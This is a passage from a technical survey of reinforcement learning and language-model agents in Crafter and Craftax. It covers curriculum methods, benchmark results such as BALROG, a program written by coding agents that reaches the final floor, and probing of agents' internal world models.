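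Ordinary PLR trains on both newly generated levels and levels from its store. Robust PLR, a variant, trains only on stored levels and uses new ones just to estimate regret.

**ACCEL** extends PLR by making small random changes to stored levels and keeping the edited levels that have high regret, so levels can become more complex over time.

### The results in Craftax

Matthews and colleagues compared these methods with random levels in full Craftax. They trained ten agents per method for a billion steps and tested them all on the same 20 ordinary worlds. PLR did best and was the only method significantly better than random levels. Robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL performed about as well as random levels. The third version of ACCEL, which swaps any two tiles in the surface map, did worst.

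Twenty worlds is a small test. In later experiments, Zhu and colleagues ran ten episodes on each of 1,024 worlds, and one agent's average return had a standard error of about 0.19 points. With the same variability, the standard error for 20 worlds would be about 1.4 points. Every method played the same 20 worlds, so some of that error cancels out in the comparison, but a small lead could still depend on which worlds were used.

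Training on random levels works well partly because almost every world Craftax generates is playable and useful for training. In the mazes where researchers developed level-selection methods, many random levels are trivial or impossible, so selection helps a great deal. In Craftax, Robust PLR spends many of its steps on useful worlds without learning from them.

### Why an agent's own curriculum is a bad test

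Agents trained with unrestricted tile swaps collected diamonds over four times as often on their own edited levels as on ordinary ones. Another version of ACCEL makes only plausible swaps, such as stone for ore. Its agents reached the Gnomish Mines in 1% of episodes on their own levels and almost never on ordinary ones.

A success rate on the agent's own curriculum depends on both the agent's skill and the teacher's choice of levels. If the teacher finds maps with diamonds near the start, the rate rises even when the agent has learned nothing. The agent may also learn habits that suit only those maps, such as searching near the start and then giving up.

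Success rates on training levels can also fail to show progress. Mitsides and colleagues trained agents on levels that grew harder as the agents improved. The average success rate on those levels stayed near 50%, while the return in the ordinary game kept rising. A fair test therefore requires levels that the teacher, which selects the training levels, did not help choose.

### Better curricula since 2025

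Monette and colleagues replaced PLR's sampling rule with a method called NCC, which learns how often to use each stored level. If *y* is the list of probabilities and *s* the list of scores, the teacher maximises

$$y^{\top} s + \alpha H(y)$$

where *H*(*y*) is the entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more even. The weight α stops the teacher from putting everything on a single level. With their extended learnability score, the method beat PLR in Craftax. An existing method called SFL did about as well with the same score, so the gain probably came from the score and not from the new way of choosing levels. Their proof that training converges covers regret but not learnability.

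They also tested agents on the solvable levels where the agents did worst. In mazes, where exact regret is available, NCC with regret did much better than the other methods on this test. In Craftax, the results roughly matched those for average performance.

Selecting which ordinary worlds to train on may bring little further improvement in Craftax. Mitsides and colleagues trained agents for two billion steps and tested them on 1,024 unseen ordinary worlds. The best baseline, with a return of 41.6, trained on a new random world every episode. It did at least as well as PLR and SFL, which select their training worlds. A likely reason is that a different random world only rearranges the terrain, while the fights that keep agents out of the mines stay the same.

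DiCode is a training method that changes more than the terrain. A language model writes each training level as a program that can set the agent's starting equipment, alter the rules of combat and choose a goal. An early level might provide workbenches and require iron armour, and the next might require more without providing the workbenches. The language model receives the agent's success rates, and the ordinary game always takes up 20% of training. DiCode reached a return of 48.6, and its agents entered the mines in 32% of episodes, compared with 9% for the best baseline.

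When the language model could choose only the goal and not change the world, the return fell to 42.8. When the model had no information about the agent's progress, the return fell to 41.1, no better than plain training. The higher return therefore depended on both the altered worlds and the feedback.

Zhu and colleagues' hand-written curriculum reached a return of 46.7, which shows that a language model isn't essential. It is less clear which parts of the curriculum matter. Starting agents without their earlier progress, or no longer adjusting the difficulty, barely changed the return. Doing both reduced it to 45.1, but the three runs varied so much that the drop could be chance.

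DiCode trains its agents under many different rules but tests them only under Craftax's normal ones. A high return therefore shows that altered worlds are good training for ordinary Craftax, but not that the agents could cope if the rules changed again.

Other new methods have not yet been shown to work well in Craftax. *TRACED* (2025) estimates regret partly from how badly a model predicts what happens next. It outperformed PLR and ACCEL in mazes and a two-legged walking task with half as many training updates. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that replay methods fail as environments grow, because random generation rarely produces the hard levels they need. It also reports that a learned generator does much better.

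### Learning a rule during the episode

When the amount of wood needed to craft a table changed, the SCALAR system described earlier recovered only between episodes, after a language model had analysed new runs and corrected the plan.

Craftax reshuffles which potion colour has which effect every episode, so an agent has to learn the effects as it plays. The network's weights stay fixed during play, so the agent has to keep what it learns in its memory. Published returns and achievement rates don't show whether any trained agent does this. A direct test would compare how often an agent drinks a colour that healed it earlier in the episode with how often it drinks one that hurt it.

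There are reasons to expect little from current agents. If the six colours are equally common, a player has to find nearly four potions on average to get two of the same colour, and agents seldom get beyond the second floor. Memory is another limit. The transformer used by Zhu and colleagues has two layers that each look back 128 steps, so it can use information from at most about 256 steps ago. Episodes with their trained agents last around 1,460 steps on average, so an agent could easily forget a potion's effect before it finds another of the same colour.

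Language models can do something similar in a much simpler setting. *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) uses a text game in which potions change the colour, size or shape of stones. The effects stay the same for ten short trials and then change. In one episode, a model tried the potions, wrote down that yellow turned round stones pointy and orange turned pointy stones round, and used its notes to plan combinations. The player receives the result of every action in words, and nothing attacks it.

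XLand-MiniGrid, a fast grid world released in 2023, tests on a large scale whether agents can adapt to new rules. Each task combines a goal, some rules and a set of objects. A rule might turn two objects into a third when they are next to each other. According to *ARM-FM* (2025), the agent doesn't know the rules, the objects start in random places, and using the wrong object can make the task unsolvable. An agent that has learned one fixed recipe will therefore fail on most other tasks.

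NCC made its largest gain over earlier methods here, but only when it used learnability to choose the tasks. This gain is better evidence of broad generalisation than a high return in Craftax, because the rules themselves vary here.

Each XLand-MiniGrid task is small, however. Matthews and colleagues contrast wide generalisation in XLand-MiniGrid, which has a huge range of simple tasks, with deep exploration in Craftax, which has one very long task on endless similar maps. An agent in XLand-MiniGrid can use a rule soon after discovering it, whereas in Craftax it may have to remember a potion's effect for hundreds of steps while it finds food, fights and looks for the next ladder.

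## How well do language models play, and what can they program?

The training data of language models usually includes a good deal of text about Minecraft and NetHack. Researchers use this knowledge either by letting the model choose every action or by having it write a program that plays without it. In the experiments described here, most of them with models from 2024, models that choose every action complete at most about two fifths of Crafter's achievements. Programs written by models have gone much further. In November 2026, Gallego reported one, written by coding agents, that reaches the last floor of full Craftax in half of its games.

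### Turning a game into text

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on six games, including Crafter, MiniHack and NetHack. At each step, the model receives a description of the situation and must answer with the name of an action. If the answer isn't a valid action, the test software reports the error to the model and carries out a default action, such as doing nothing.

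The Crafter instructions list all 22 achievements and explain each action, including which materials and workbenches each tool needs. A language model therefore starts with most of the technology tree, which a reinforcement learner has to discover. SPRING, an earlier agent on Hafner's scoreboard, went further by giving GPT-4 the Crafter paper itself.

The description of the current view is much less complete. The player can see 63 cells, but one example in the paper mentions only a patch of grass to the west, a tree three steps to the north-west, a cow three steps to the west, and the grass in front of the player. The text also gives the player's health, food, water, energy and supplies. The model can look back over the last 16 observations, and in a second version of the test it also receives a picture of the current view.

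BALROG reports the percentage of Crafter's 22 achievements that a model completes in a game, averaged over ten games. This is close to the return as a percentage of the maximum, but it differs from the Crafter score, which gives more weight to rare achievements.

NetHack needs a different measure because players can collect many points without getting closer to winning. Paglieri and colleagues used records of human games to calculate how often players who reached each dungeon level or experience level went on to win. A model's progress is the higher of the percentages for the dungeon level and the experience level it reached. According to Epoch AI, the scale covers 50 dungeon levels and 30 experience levels. Most human players who get through the first few levels still lose, so a model that gets only that far scores almost nothing.

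### How the models of 2024 played

The table gives some of the Crafter results, in percent. For the last column, the researchers redrew the game in 3D with Minecraft's graphics, which the models had probably seen more often in training.

| Model | Text only | Text and image | Text and Minecraft-style image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7 | 37.3 | 25.5 |
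| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.2 | 33.5 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.9 | 19.9 | 17.3 |

GPT-4o's score of 33.1% amounts to about seven achievements per game, roughly half the average for Hafner's human players. The smallest model tested, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, scored 12.7%, barely more than the 10% a random player gets. The models collected wood, made simple tools, drank and fought, but didn't build shelters for the night.

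The familiar Minecraft-style images didn't help any of these models. Most differences between the columns are small compared with their standard errors of two to four points, so it is hard to tell whether pictures generally helped or hurt. The clearest change is Claude's drop from 37.3% to 25.5% with the Minecraft-style images.

In NetHack, the best of 13 models was OpenAI's o1-preview, with 1.57% progress, and seven models scored zero. The best single game, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, ended at dungeon level 3. Models often ended the game shortly after starting by leaving through the dungeon entrance, or died from eating rotten food. When Paglieri and colleagues asked about these actions in a separate conversation, the models correctly described the danger, a mismatch the paper calls a "knowing-doing" gap. During a game, the model has to recall the danger of rotten food without a question to remind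 it.

These results are two years old and shouldn't be used to judge current models. The official BALROG leaderboard accepts new entries every week. Some entries combine a model with a special prompting method, so a higher score doesn't always mean the model itself has improved.

### When does it help to make a plan?

Language-model agents are often prompted to write down a plan before every action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is too often. They ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 100 Crafter games for each planning interval, using BALROG's text descriptions.

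| Planning | Share of maximum reward (%) | Words and symbols written (tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 34.3 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 37.9 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 34.9 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used over three times as much text as planning every four steps and lost nearly all the benefit. The researchers explain this by comparing the old plan with a new one. If *V* is the expected future reward, *c* the current situation and *p* the plan, a new plan brings an average gain of

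$$A_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c, p_{\text{new}}) - V(c, p_{\text{old}})\right]$$

The agent should plan only when this gain outweighs the computing time and instability that planning adds. An agent that drops a plan to collect iron for one to find food, then switches back two steps later, walks back and forth and gets neither. In a simpler game where agents search for a route through a partly hidden network, those that planned at every step backtracked most often, though those that never planned also backtracked a lot.

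The best planning interval depends on the model. A smaller Llama model with eight billion parameters did worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did much worse when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the markers for plans with those for reasoning.

A model told to plan "only when necessary" usually planned at every step or not at all. The researchers therefore trained the eight-billion-parameter model to decide when to plan. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals, and was then trained further with PPO. The resulting agent earned 38.7% of the maximum reward. A version trained the same way, but with the plans removed from the games, earned 29.8%.

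Imitation was essential. When Paglieri and colleagues skipped it and used only PPO, the agent that could plan earned 21.0%, while the one that couldn't earned 27.4%. They also emphasise that their small agent beat the 70-billion-parameter model's best result with 85% less text. The reduction in text is real, but the 0.8-point lead is too small to mean much.

No agent found a diamond on its own. The trained planner collected one after about 20 attempts when a person wrote its plans. The person told it, for example, to look for iron in the east and later to put the furnace close to the table. With such instructions it also sealed itself into a cave for the night, which no agent had done alone. The planner could evidently carry out the steps of a long task that it didn't manage to organise by itself.

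### Writing a program instead

A language model that plays directly has to produce an answer for every action, and a successful game of Craftax takes tens of thousands of actions. If the model instead writes a program beforehand, the program can play without the model. An optimised version of Gallego's program takes about ten microseconds per action.

In NetHack, programs took an early lead over neural networks, and the best agent at the time of BALROG was still written by hand. Gallego gave the programming to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run code and inspect the results. Claude Code and Codex, running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, took turns improving a single C program.

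During development, the coding agents could read the game's source code and restart a game from any saved moment. The program they wrote has no access to the source code or the game's hidden state during play. At each step it receives the usual view of 99 cells, with eight numbers for each cell, and 51 numbers for the player's condition and supplies. It has to map each floor itself, including the ladders and resources it has passed, and estimate where enemies are.

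### Five kinds of feedback

The aim was to reach floor 8, the Graveyard. A player can't skip a floor, so the chance of getting there is a product of eight chances:

$$P(\text{reach floor 8}) = \prod_{k=0}^{7} P(\text{reach floor } k+1 \mid \text{reached floor } k)$$

An average chance of 48% per floor gives an overall chance of 0.3%. To raise the overall chance to 50%, the program needs an average of about 92% per floor.

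Whenever progress slowed, Gallego changed the feedback that the coding agents received. After development ended, every saved version of the program played the same 2,048 new worlds. The table shows the return, out of 226, for the last version from each stage.

| Feedback | Reached floor 8 (%) | Average return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Results of whole games | 0.29 | 84.5 |
| Success rate on each floor | 10.45 | 134.2 |
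| Games continued from saved moments | 15.09 | 144.7 |
| Success of separate goals, such as a trip for food | 30.18 | 153.2 |
| Accuracy of the program's own estimates, with further work on goals | 50.49 | 167.0 |

Given results from whole games, the agents quickly raised the return from 56 to 84, then stopped improving. Only six of the 2,048 games reached floor 8, so the agents had almost no evidence of whether changes to the late game helped.

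Feedback on each floor let different agents work on different floors. The software checked that a change made for floor 5, for example, did not alter the program's behaviour on earlier floors.

The next stage saved the complete game, including the program's memory, each time the program reached certain points. The old and new versions of the program then played from the same save to the end of the game. The agents could test late-game changes much faster because they no longer had to replay the early floors each time.

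Some problems involved several floors. In about a third of the games that reached the Ice Realm on floor 7, the player died on a trip back to an earlier floor. The Ice Realm has no animals to eat, so the player may have to return to floor 6 for food. Gallego made these trips a separate goal with its own coding agent, and the chance of getting through the Ice Realm rose from 41% to 64%. In the next round, the program also gained a list of unfinished goals, which let it stop exploring to fetch food and then resume.

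In the last kind of feedback, the software compared the program's estimates with the true state of the game. The comparison showed, for example, that the program didn't predict shots from enemies at point-blank range. Correcting this reduced unpredicted hits from 1,778 to 825 in a set of 400 continued games. The agents also added a safety check that simulates 24 short sequences of events and rejects actions likely to be fatal. The rise to 50.49% can't be credited to better estimates alone, because the agents were adding goals and reorganising the program at the same time.

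### Why a more successful step can be worse

A program may improve at one step of a game and become less likely to finish it. Gallego illustrates this with two ways of carrying out a subgoal. The first succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the player weak, with only a 20% chance of reaching the final goal. The second succeeds 80% of the time and leaves the player well supplied, with a 50% chance. If failure at the subgoal ends the attempt, the overall chances are

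$$0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$$

An agent that selected changes by success at the subgoal would choose the first and more than halve its chance of finishing.

Those numbers are invented, but the same thing happened in the experiments. Three changes for floors 3 and 4 each made the program about eight percentage points more likely to reach floor 5, but didn't reliably make it more likely to reach floor 8. Another change made it 1.85 points less likely to reach floor 3 and 4.33 points more likely to reach floor 8. Across 15 changes from one round, those that helped most with the next floor tended to help least with the last one. The rank correlation was −0.71, although 15 changes are too few for a precise estimate.

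Better information can have the same effect. The agents tried a planner that tracked food and water on every floor. It roughly halved the time the player spent awake without water, but arrivals at floor 8 fell by 2.34 points because the planner sent the player to water that enemies were guarding.

For this reason, every change in Gallego's later stages was judged by its effect on reaching floor 8. Reinforcement learning has a similar aim, but the usual discounting gives almost no weight to a consequence several thousand steps later. The coding agents could measure such a consequence directly by resuming play from a saved state.

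### Beating the boss, and three control experiments

To win the game, an agent must defeat the Necromancer on the last floor, floor 8. The version that reached this floor in 50.49% of games won 8.94% of all games. Gallego then had the agents work on the boss fight alone, with changes that took effect only on floor 8. The new version reached the floor in the same 1,034 worlds and won 28.37% of all games. Among games that reached the floor, the win rate rose from 18% to 56%.

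Gallego ran three controls to test whether the feedback mattered. The round that introduced feedback on each floor used about 1.3 million output tokens, more than all earlier development combined, so the extra work alone might have ended the plateau. In the first control, agents started from the same program with the same budget, but Gallego told them only to reach the last floor. They soon thought of measuring each floor separately, but their program reached floor 8 in only 1.46% of games, compared with 4.74% in the main experiment.

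The second control left out the idea of goals that span several floors. The agents still divided the work by floor and reached 21.78%, compared with 28.08%.

In the third, agents started with the full method but without any program. They never reached floor 8. Because none of the continued games got there, they couldn't accept any of the 31 changes they proposed. The main experiment reached floor 8 in only 0.29% of games with a similar budget, so the difference is small. The failure mainly shows that changes can be judged by final success only if the program occasionally succeeds.

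Each control was a single run, so luck may account for some of the differences. Gallego also introduced each new kind of feedback after studying the program's failures, so the coding agents reached 50.49% under a researcher's direction.

### One program for many tasks

The finished program was good at only one thing, heading for the Graveyard. Gallego wanted to reuse its abilities for other tasks without starting a new search for each.

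Coding agents first split the program into general skills, such as finding a path, remembering the map and making tools, and a list of 149 rules that determine what to do and when. To check that the split had not changed the program's behavior, the software compared the old and new versions over 15.6 million decisions and found no differences.

The agents then wrote a goal compiler, a short Python program that turns a task description into new rules. A task might be to go down to floor 1, return to the surface, collect six pieces of coal, keep at least two from then on, and go to floor 2. The compiler creates a rule for carrying out these stages and places it below the survival rules. The finished compiler and the rules it produces run without a language model.

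Five separate searches each produced a compiler, using 16 training tasks with two to four stages. Gallego tested all five on 48 new tasks with two to eight stages, in 32 worlds per task. The comparison programs used the original rules but could not spend the reserved materials. One also followed a simple fixed procedure for completing the stages in order.

| Method | All tasks (%) | 2–4 stages (%) | 5–6 stages (%) | 7–8 stages (%) |
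|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original rules with protected reserves | 36.20 | 57.03 | 34.18 | 17.38 |
| The same, with a simple fixed procedure | 36.91 | not given | not given | not given |
| Goal compilers | 71.30 | 74.88 | 71.80 | 67.23 |

The original rules ignore the task, but a player following them passes through several floors and picks up materials, which is enough to complete some short tasks by accident. The fixed procedure added less than a point, so listing the stages in order wasn't the hard part. Protected reserves often stopped the player from crafting, because a tool required materials the player had to keep. The compilers learned to write rules that gathered more than the task required and planned routes accordingly.

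The compilers also did about as well as separate searches for individual tasks. On 12 of the tasks, they completed 69.48%, compared with 65.62% for a coding agent that knew the task in advance and could test three solutions.

The test tasks combined familiar parts in new ways, using only the first four floors and four materials. The program already had the skills to reach those floors and collect those materials. Combining such skills is probably easier than acquiring them, which may be why the neural goal-conditioned agents described earlier struggled to combine getting a stone pickaxe with walking to the iron.

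### Is this a fair comparison with reinforcement learning?

Even the first version of Gallego's program had an average return of 56, higher than any of the trained agents described earlier. The final version averaged 167, or 74% of the maximum. But the coding agents had advantages that ordinary reinforcement learners lack:

- The source code gave them every recipe, enemy and damage value before the first game.
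- They could restart from saved moments and check the program's estimates against hidden information.
- The language models brought general knowledge of programming, games and search methods.
- A researcher studied the failures and suggested new approaches.

Some learning systems have had part of this help. SCALAR restarted training from saved states, and CODE-SHARP's language model read the source code, but both still learned their skills through reinforcement learning.

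Developing the program also took a lot of game experience. In each of two rounds, the agents collected saved moments from 16,384 games. Games by a later version lasted about 48,000 steps on average, so each collection probably took hundreds of millions of steps, a similar scale to the reinforcement learners' billion-step runs.

Returns are therefore not a fair way to rank the two approaches. The result does show that Craftax's normal observation contains enough information to reach the last floor in at least half of all worlds, and to win in more than a quarter. Trained agents get low returns because such a policy is hard to find from the reward alone, not because the maps are impossible or information is missing.

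### Can readable source code replace training?

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model*. They gave Codex the source code of various environments and had it write programs, which it could test and revise. As in Gallego's work, the finished programs received only the normal observations.

The programs beat a standard model-free learner in 15 of 16 tasks. In a MiniGrid task that requires finding a key and opening a door, the coding agent needed an average of 1,789 steps of testing to reach 80% success, whereas DreamerV3 needed 400,000. Removing the intermediate rewards hardly affected most of the programs, but the reinforcement learners often failed completely without them.

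None of these tasks comes from a crafting game. MiniGrid and BabyAI are the closest, with keys, doors and objects to carry, but they have no hunger or technology tree. The programs were weaker on tasks that needed fine control of movement. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, where the agent could study only recorded data, the programs averaged 59.9 points, compared with 80.6 for the best learning method.

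Zhang and colleagues also repeated the 16 tasks without giving Codex the source code. The programs written with the code did better in eight tasks, worse in three and equally well in five, including all four MiniGrid tasks, where success was 100% either way. Most of the advantage over reinforcement learning remained without the source code, so it must have come from the model's general abilities and from testing. The model may also have remembered some of the code from its training, because the environments are well-known public software.

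The source code helped most when the agent couldn't experiment. In a simulated kitchen where the agent had only recordings, few of which showed the whole task, programs written with the source code scored 96.2, against 40.9 without it. Gallego didn't test a version without source code, so it isn't clear how much of the success in Craftax depends on it. Craftax has many more rules than MiniGrid, and an agent would need a long time to discover the effect of an ice enchantment by experiment.

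Programs written by a coding agent can also be brittle. When Zhang and colleagues changed the size of the view in MiniGrid, the success rate of programs that had always succeeded dropped to between 0% and 11%, because they were written for the old format. The agent then revised each program once, without playing the game, and success returned to nearly 100%. In the combat game StarCraft II, a similarly revised program won 94% of the time when the armies grew from 8 against 9 to 10 against 11, but never won at 27 against 30.

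## What do trained agents represent about their world?

An ordinary PPO agent trained on Craftax-Classic places a higher value on a diamond when it holds an iron pickaxe, and on water when its water level is low. This doesn't show that the agent can predict what its actions will do. The strongest evidence of such predictions in an agent without an explicit world model comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Researchers found plans in a Sokoban agent's network activity, edited them, and saw the agent follow the edited plans. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment in Craftax.

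### Why these games suit the question

Researchers need to know the true state of a network's surroundings to find out what it has learned about them. A crafting game stores the exact contents of every cell, including those off the screen. The state is also easy to edit. The symbolic observation in full Craftax (Matthews et al.) has a separate number for each supply and each bodily need, so an experimenter can make the player thirsty by changing one entry. Researchers can then work out from the rules how the agent should respond to an edit. For example, a diamond should be worth less to a player without an iron pickaxe.

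A finding about a network can still mean several different things. Suppose the player is standing near a lake:

- Information about the lake is *decodable* if someone can tell from the network's internal activity that there is water in view.
- The network *uses* that information if changing it changes the network's actions or estimates.
- The network contains a *predictive model* if it represents what actions will do, such as that drinking raises the water level by one.

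Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reserve the term "world model" for a predictive model. They require an estimate P̂ of the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, with a limited error:

$$\left|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \epsilon$$

By this definition, even a perfect representation of the current scene is not a world model.

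A classifier can sometimes predict an agent's next achievement from the agent's network even if the agent is not working towards that achievement. In an experiment with Crafter, Moon and colleagues froze the image-processing part of their PPO agent and trained a simple classifier on its output to predict the next achievement. The classifier chose correctly among 22 achievements 44.9% of the time, compared with 4.5% for uniform guessing, although the median probability it gave the correct one was only 24%. If the output indicates that the player has wood and is next to a table, the classifier itself can learn that a pickaxe often comes next.

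### Editing a scene and comparing the critic's estimates

Naderi and colleagues tested which information a critic uses. They froze their Craftax-Classic agent's network after 10 billion training steps and recorded 10,000 new episodes. They then edited selected observations and compared the critic's estimates of future reward. For each set of edits, they used the game's rules to decide how the critic should rank the versions, and they call this ranking the expected ordering. The success rate is the share of scenes in which the critic's ranking matched the expected ordering.

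The diamond test starts from the moment just before the agent collects its first diamond in an episode. The player is facing the diamond and holding an iron pickaxe. The researchers compared four versions of this scene: with both, with only the diamond, with only the pickaxe, and with neither. To remove the diamond, they replaced every visible diamond with stone. The version with both should have the highest value:

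$$V(\text{diamond, pickaxe}) > \max\begin{cases} V(\text{diamond, no pickaxe}) \\ V(\text{no diamond, pickaxe}) \\ V(\text{no diamond, no pickaxe}) \end{cases}$$

The researchers excluded 21 scenes in which the player was carrying the materials to make a pickaxe, because a player with those materials but no pickaxe might seem to have two rewards ahead, one for the pickaxe and one for the diamond. The critic passed in 3,330 of the remaining 3,483 scenes (95.61%). A critic that ranked the four versions at random would pass in 25%.

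The iron test works the same way with a stone pickaxe. For plants, the researchers changed only whether the plant in front of the player was ripe.

The water test has eight versions of each scene. Health is 2 or 9, the player's water level is 0 or 9, and there is either water in view or grass in its place. For each health level *h* and water level *w*, the researchers calculated how much the visible water adds to the value:

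$$\Delta(h,w) = V(h,w,\text{water in view}) - V(h,w,\text{no water in view})$$

They expected Δ(2, 0), the benefit for a weak and thirsty player, to be positive and larger than the other three values. The food test uses cows in the same way.

| Expected ordering | Scenes | Success (%) | Random ranking (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe ranks highest of four | 3,483 | 95.61 | 25 |
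| Iron with stone pickaxe ranks highest of four | 6,567 | 87.67 | 25 |
| Ripe plant ranks above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31 | 50 |
| Water adds most when health and water are low | 9,473 | 82.25 | 23 |
| A cow adds most when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83.24 | 23 |
| Late inventory lowers the value of both an early and a late scene | 10,000 | 89.06 | 25 |

The last row concerns the critic's estimates, which Naderi and colleagues noticed start high and fall towards zero as the agent completes achievements. In one episode, the agent had nearly everything except a diamond by step 300, and the estimate stayed low until the agent found one at step 610. The decline makes sense because each achievement gives a reward only once. But the agent has no memory, so the current observation must contain some sign of how much reward is left.

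The inventory could provide that sign, since tools never wear out. To test this, the researchers swapped the inventories between two observations from each episode, one taken a fifth of the way through and the other four fifths of the way through. The late inventory lowered the critic's estimate in both scenes in 89.06% of episodes. This is well above the random rate of 25%, which assumes that the two comparisons are independent. It is also well above 50%, which is the fairer baseline if the inventory has the same effect whatever the scene, because both comparisons would then succeed or fail together.

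### Rules of the game or signs of reward?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has formed an implicit world model. The success rates are much higher than random ranking would produce, but a critic could pass several of the tests without learning how the game's rules combine.

Imagine a critic that starts at 0.1, adds 0.4 if there is a diamond in view and adds 0.3 if the player has an iron pickaxe. Its four estimates would be:

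| | Iron pickaxe | No iron pickaxe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diamond | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No diamond | 0.4 | 0.1 |

This critic would pass the diamond test every time, even though it gives a diamond the same value whether or not the player can mine it. A stricter test would measure whether the pickaxe adds more when there is a diamond to use it on:

$$I = \left[V(\text{d, p}) - V(\text{d, no p})\right] - \left[V(\text{no d, p}) - V(\text{no d, no p})\right]$$

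Here d stands for diamond and p for pickaxe. *I* is zero for the imaginary critic and should be positive for a critic that had learned the rule. It may well be positive for the real critic, because extra items in the inventory usually lower that critic's estimates, so a pickaxe probably adds little by itself. However, the expected ordering doesn't show whether *I* is positive.

The plant test has the highest success rate, but it is also the easiest to pass, because a critic only has to associate the picture of a ripe plant with an upcoming reward. Ripeness raised the critic's value estimate by 0.65 on average, compared with a reward of 1 for eating the plant.

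The water and food tests have the lowest success rates, but they provide the best evidence that the critic combines information. They compare how much value the critic adds for visible water or food when the player's condition differs. A critic that only added up good signs would give water the same value for every player. At low health, visible water added more for a thirsty player than for one with a full water level in 98.5% of scenes, and the equivalent figure for food was 99.8%. The effect of health was less consistent, as water added more for a thirsty player at low health than at full health in 85.6% of scenes, where chance is 50%.

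The right ordering can also be hard to determine. When stone is in view, the critic usually gives a higher value to a player without a wooden pickaxe than to a player with one, although the pickaxe is needed to mine stone. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the inventory effect and list it as a limitation. But the agent mines stone in practically every episode, so it has clearly learned what to do. The critic's ordering may even be correct, because a player without the pickaxe has usually yet to earn the reward for making one. A more objective test would load each edited scene into the game, let the frozen agent play on from it many times, and compare the average discounted reward with the critic's estimate.

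Other features of the experiment also limit what it shows:

- The diamond, iron and plant scenes all come from just before a success. The critic may recognise a reward one step away without being able to tell whether the player can reach a diamond across the screen.
- Stone isn't a neutral replacement for diamond or iron, because the player can mine it too.
- Swapping inventories can create scenes the agent rarely meets, such as a player deep in a cave with nothing in hand, and a network's estimates for unfamiliar scenes may be unreliable.
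- All the results come from one training run. The confidence interval for the diamond test, 94.9% to 96.3%, describes variation between scenes, not between agents.

Without memory, whatever model the critic contains also covers only the 63 cells in view and the player's condition.

### When do values determine a world model?

Even perfect value estimates may not reveal how an environment works. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with one goal, where a cell's value is γ^*d* if the shortest path to the goal takes *d* steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, every cell three steps from the goal is worth 0.729. The values show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which cell it leads to when several are equally far away.

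More goals provide more information. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) be the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* when the goal is *g*. It is an average over the possible next situations:

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M(s',g), \qquad M(s',g) = r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)$$

Suppose an action can lead to three situations, worth 0, 0.5 and 1 for the first goal. A *Q* of 0.5 could mean that the action always leads to the second situation, or that it leads to each of the other two half the time. If the same situations are worth 1, 0 and 1 for a second goal, *Q* for that goal is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With enough different goals, only one set of probabilities fits all the values.

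Letcher and colleagues prove when a model of the environment can be recovered from an agent's values. In a finite environment without randomness, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. If an action can lead to any situation at random, the method generally needs at least as many goals as situations. In practice, it also worked with fewer goals than parts of the theory require. They trained an agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then recovered a model of the arm from the agent's values. New policies trained entirely inside that model could bring the joints to a chosen speed almost as well as possible, although the original training had rewarded only positions.

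None of these results applies to the Craftax-Classic critic, which estimates reward for one objective, gives no separate values for actions and receives only part of the map. They would be more likely to apply to LEO, the many-goal network described earlier. But full Craftax has far more possible situations than LEO's 512 goals, and the theory assumes that the agent can see everything relevant.

Richens and colleagues show that an experimenter can also recover a model from an agent's choices, without access to its values. Their method gives the agent pairs of incompatible goals and records which one it pursues. In Crafter, for instance, the experimenter could offer a choice between getting at most *k* saplings from 100 attempts and getting more than *k*. An agent that always picked the more likely option would switch at around *k* = 10, showing that its policy reflects the 10% chance of getting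 a sapling.

Their theorem covers agents that can pursue sequences of up to *n* subgoals. If such an agent's chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in the recovered model is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where *P* is the true probability. For an event with a 10% chance, *n* = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 4.5 percentage points. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model. The theorem assumes a fully visible environment, and it shows that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. Current goal-conditioned agents in Craftax are also far from meeting its condition, as their trouble with collecting iron shows.

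### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a model-free agent plans in this game, where planning means forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result.

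Their agent's memory has the same layout as the board. In each of three layers, every cell has its own list of 32 numbers, and the network updates these three times before each move. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each class *k*, a probe multiplies the numbers *g* for one cell by a list of weights and adds up the results:

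$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

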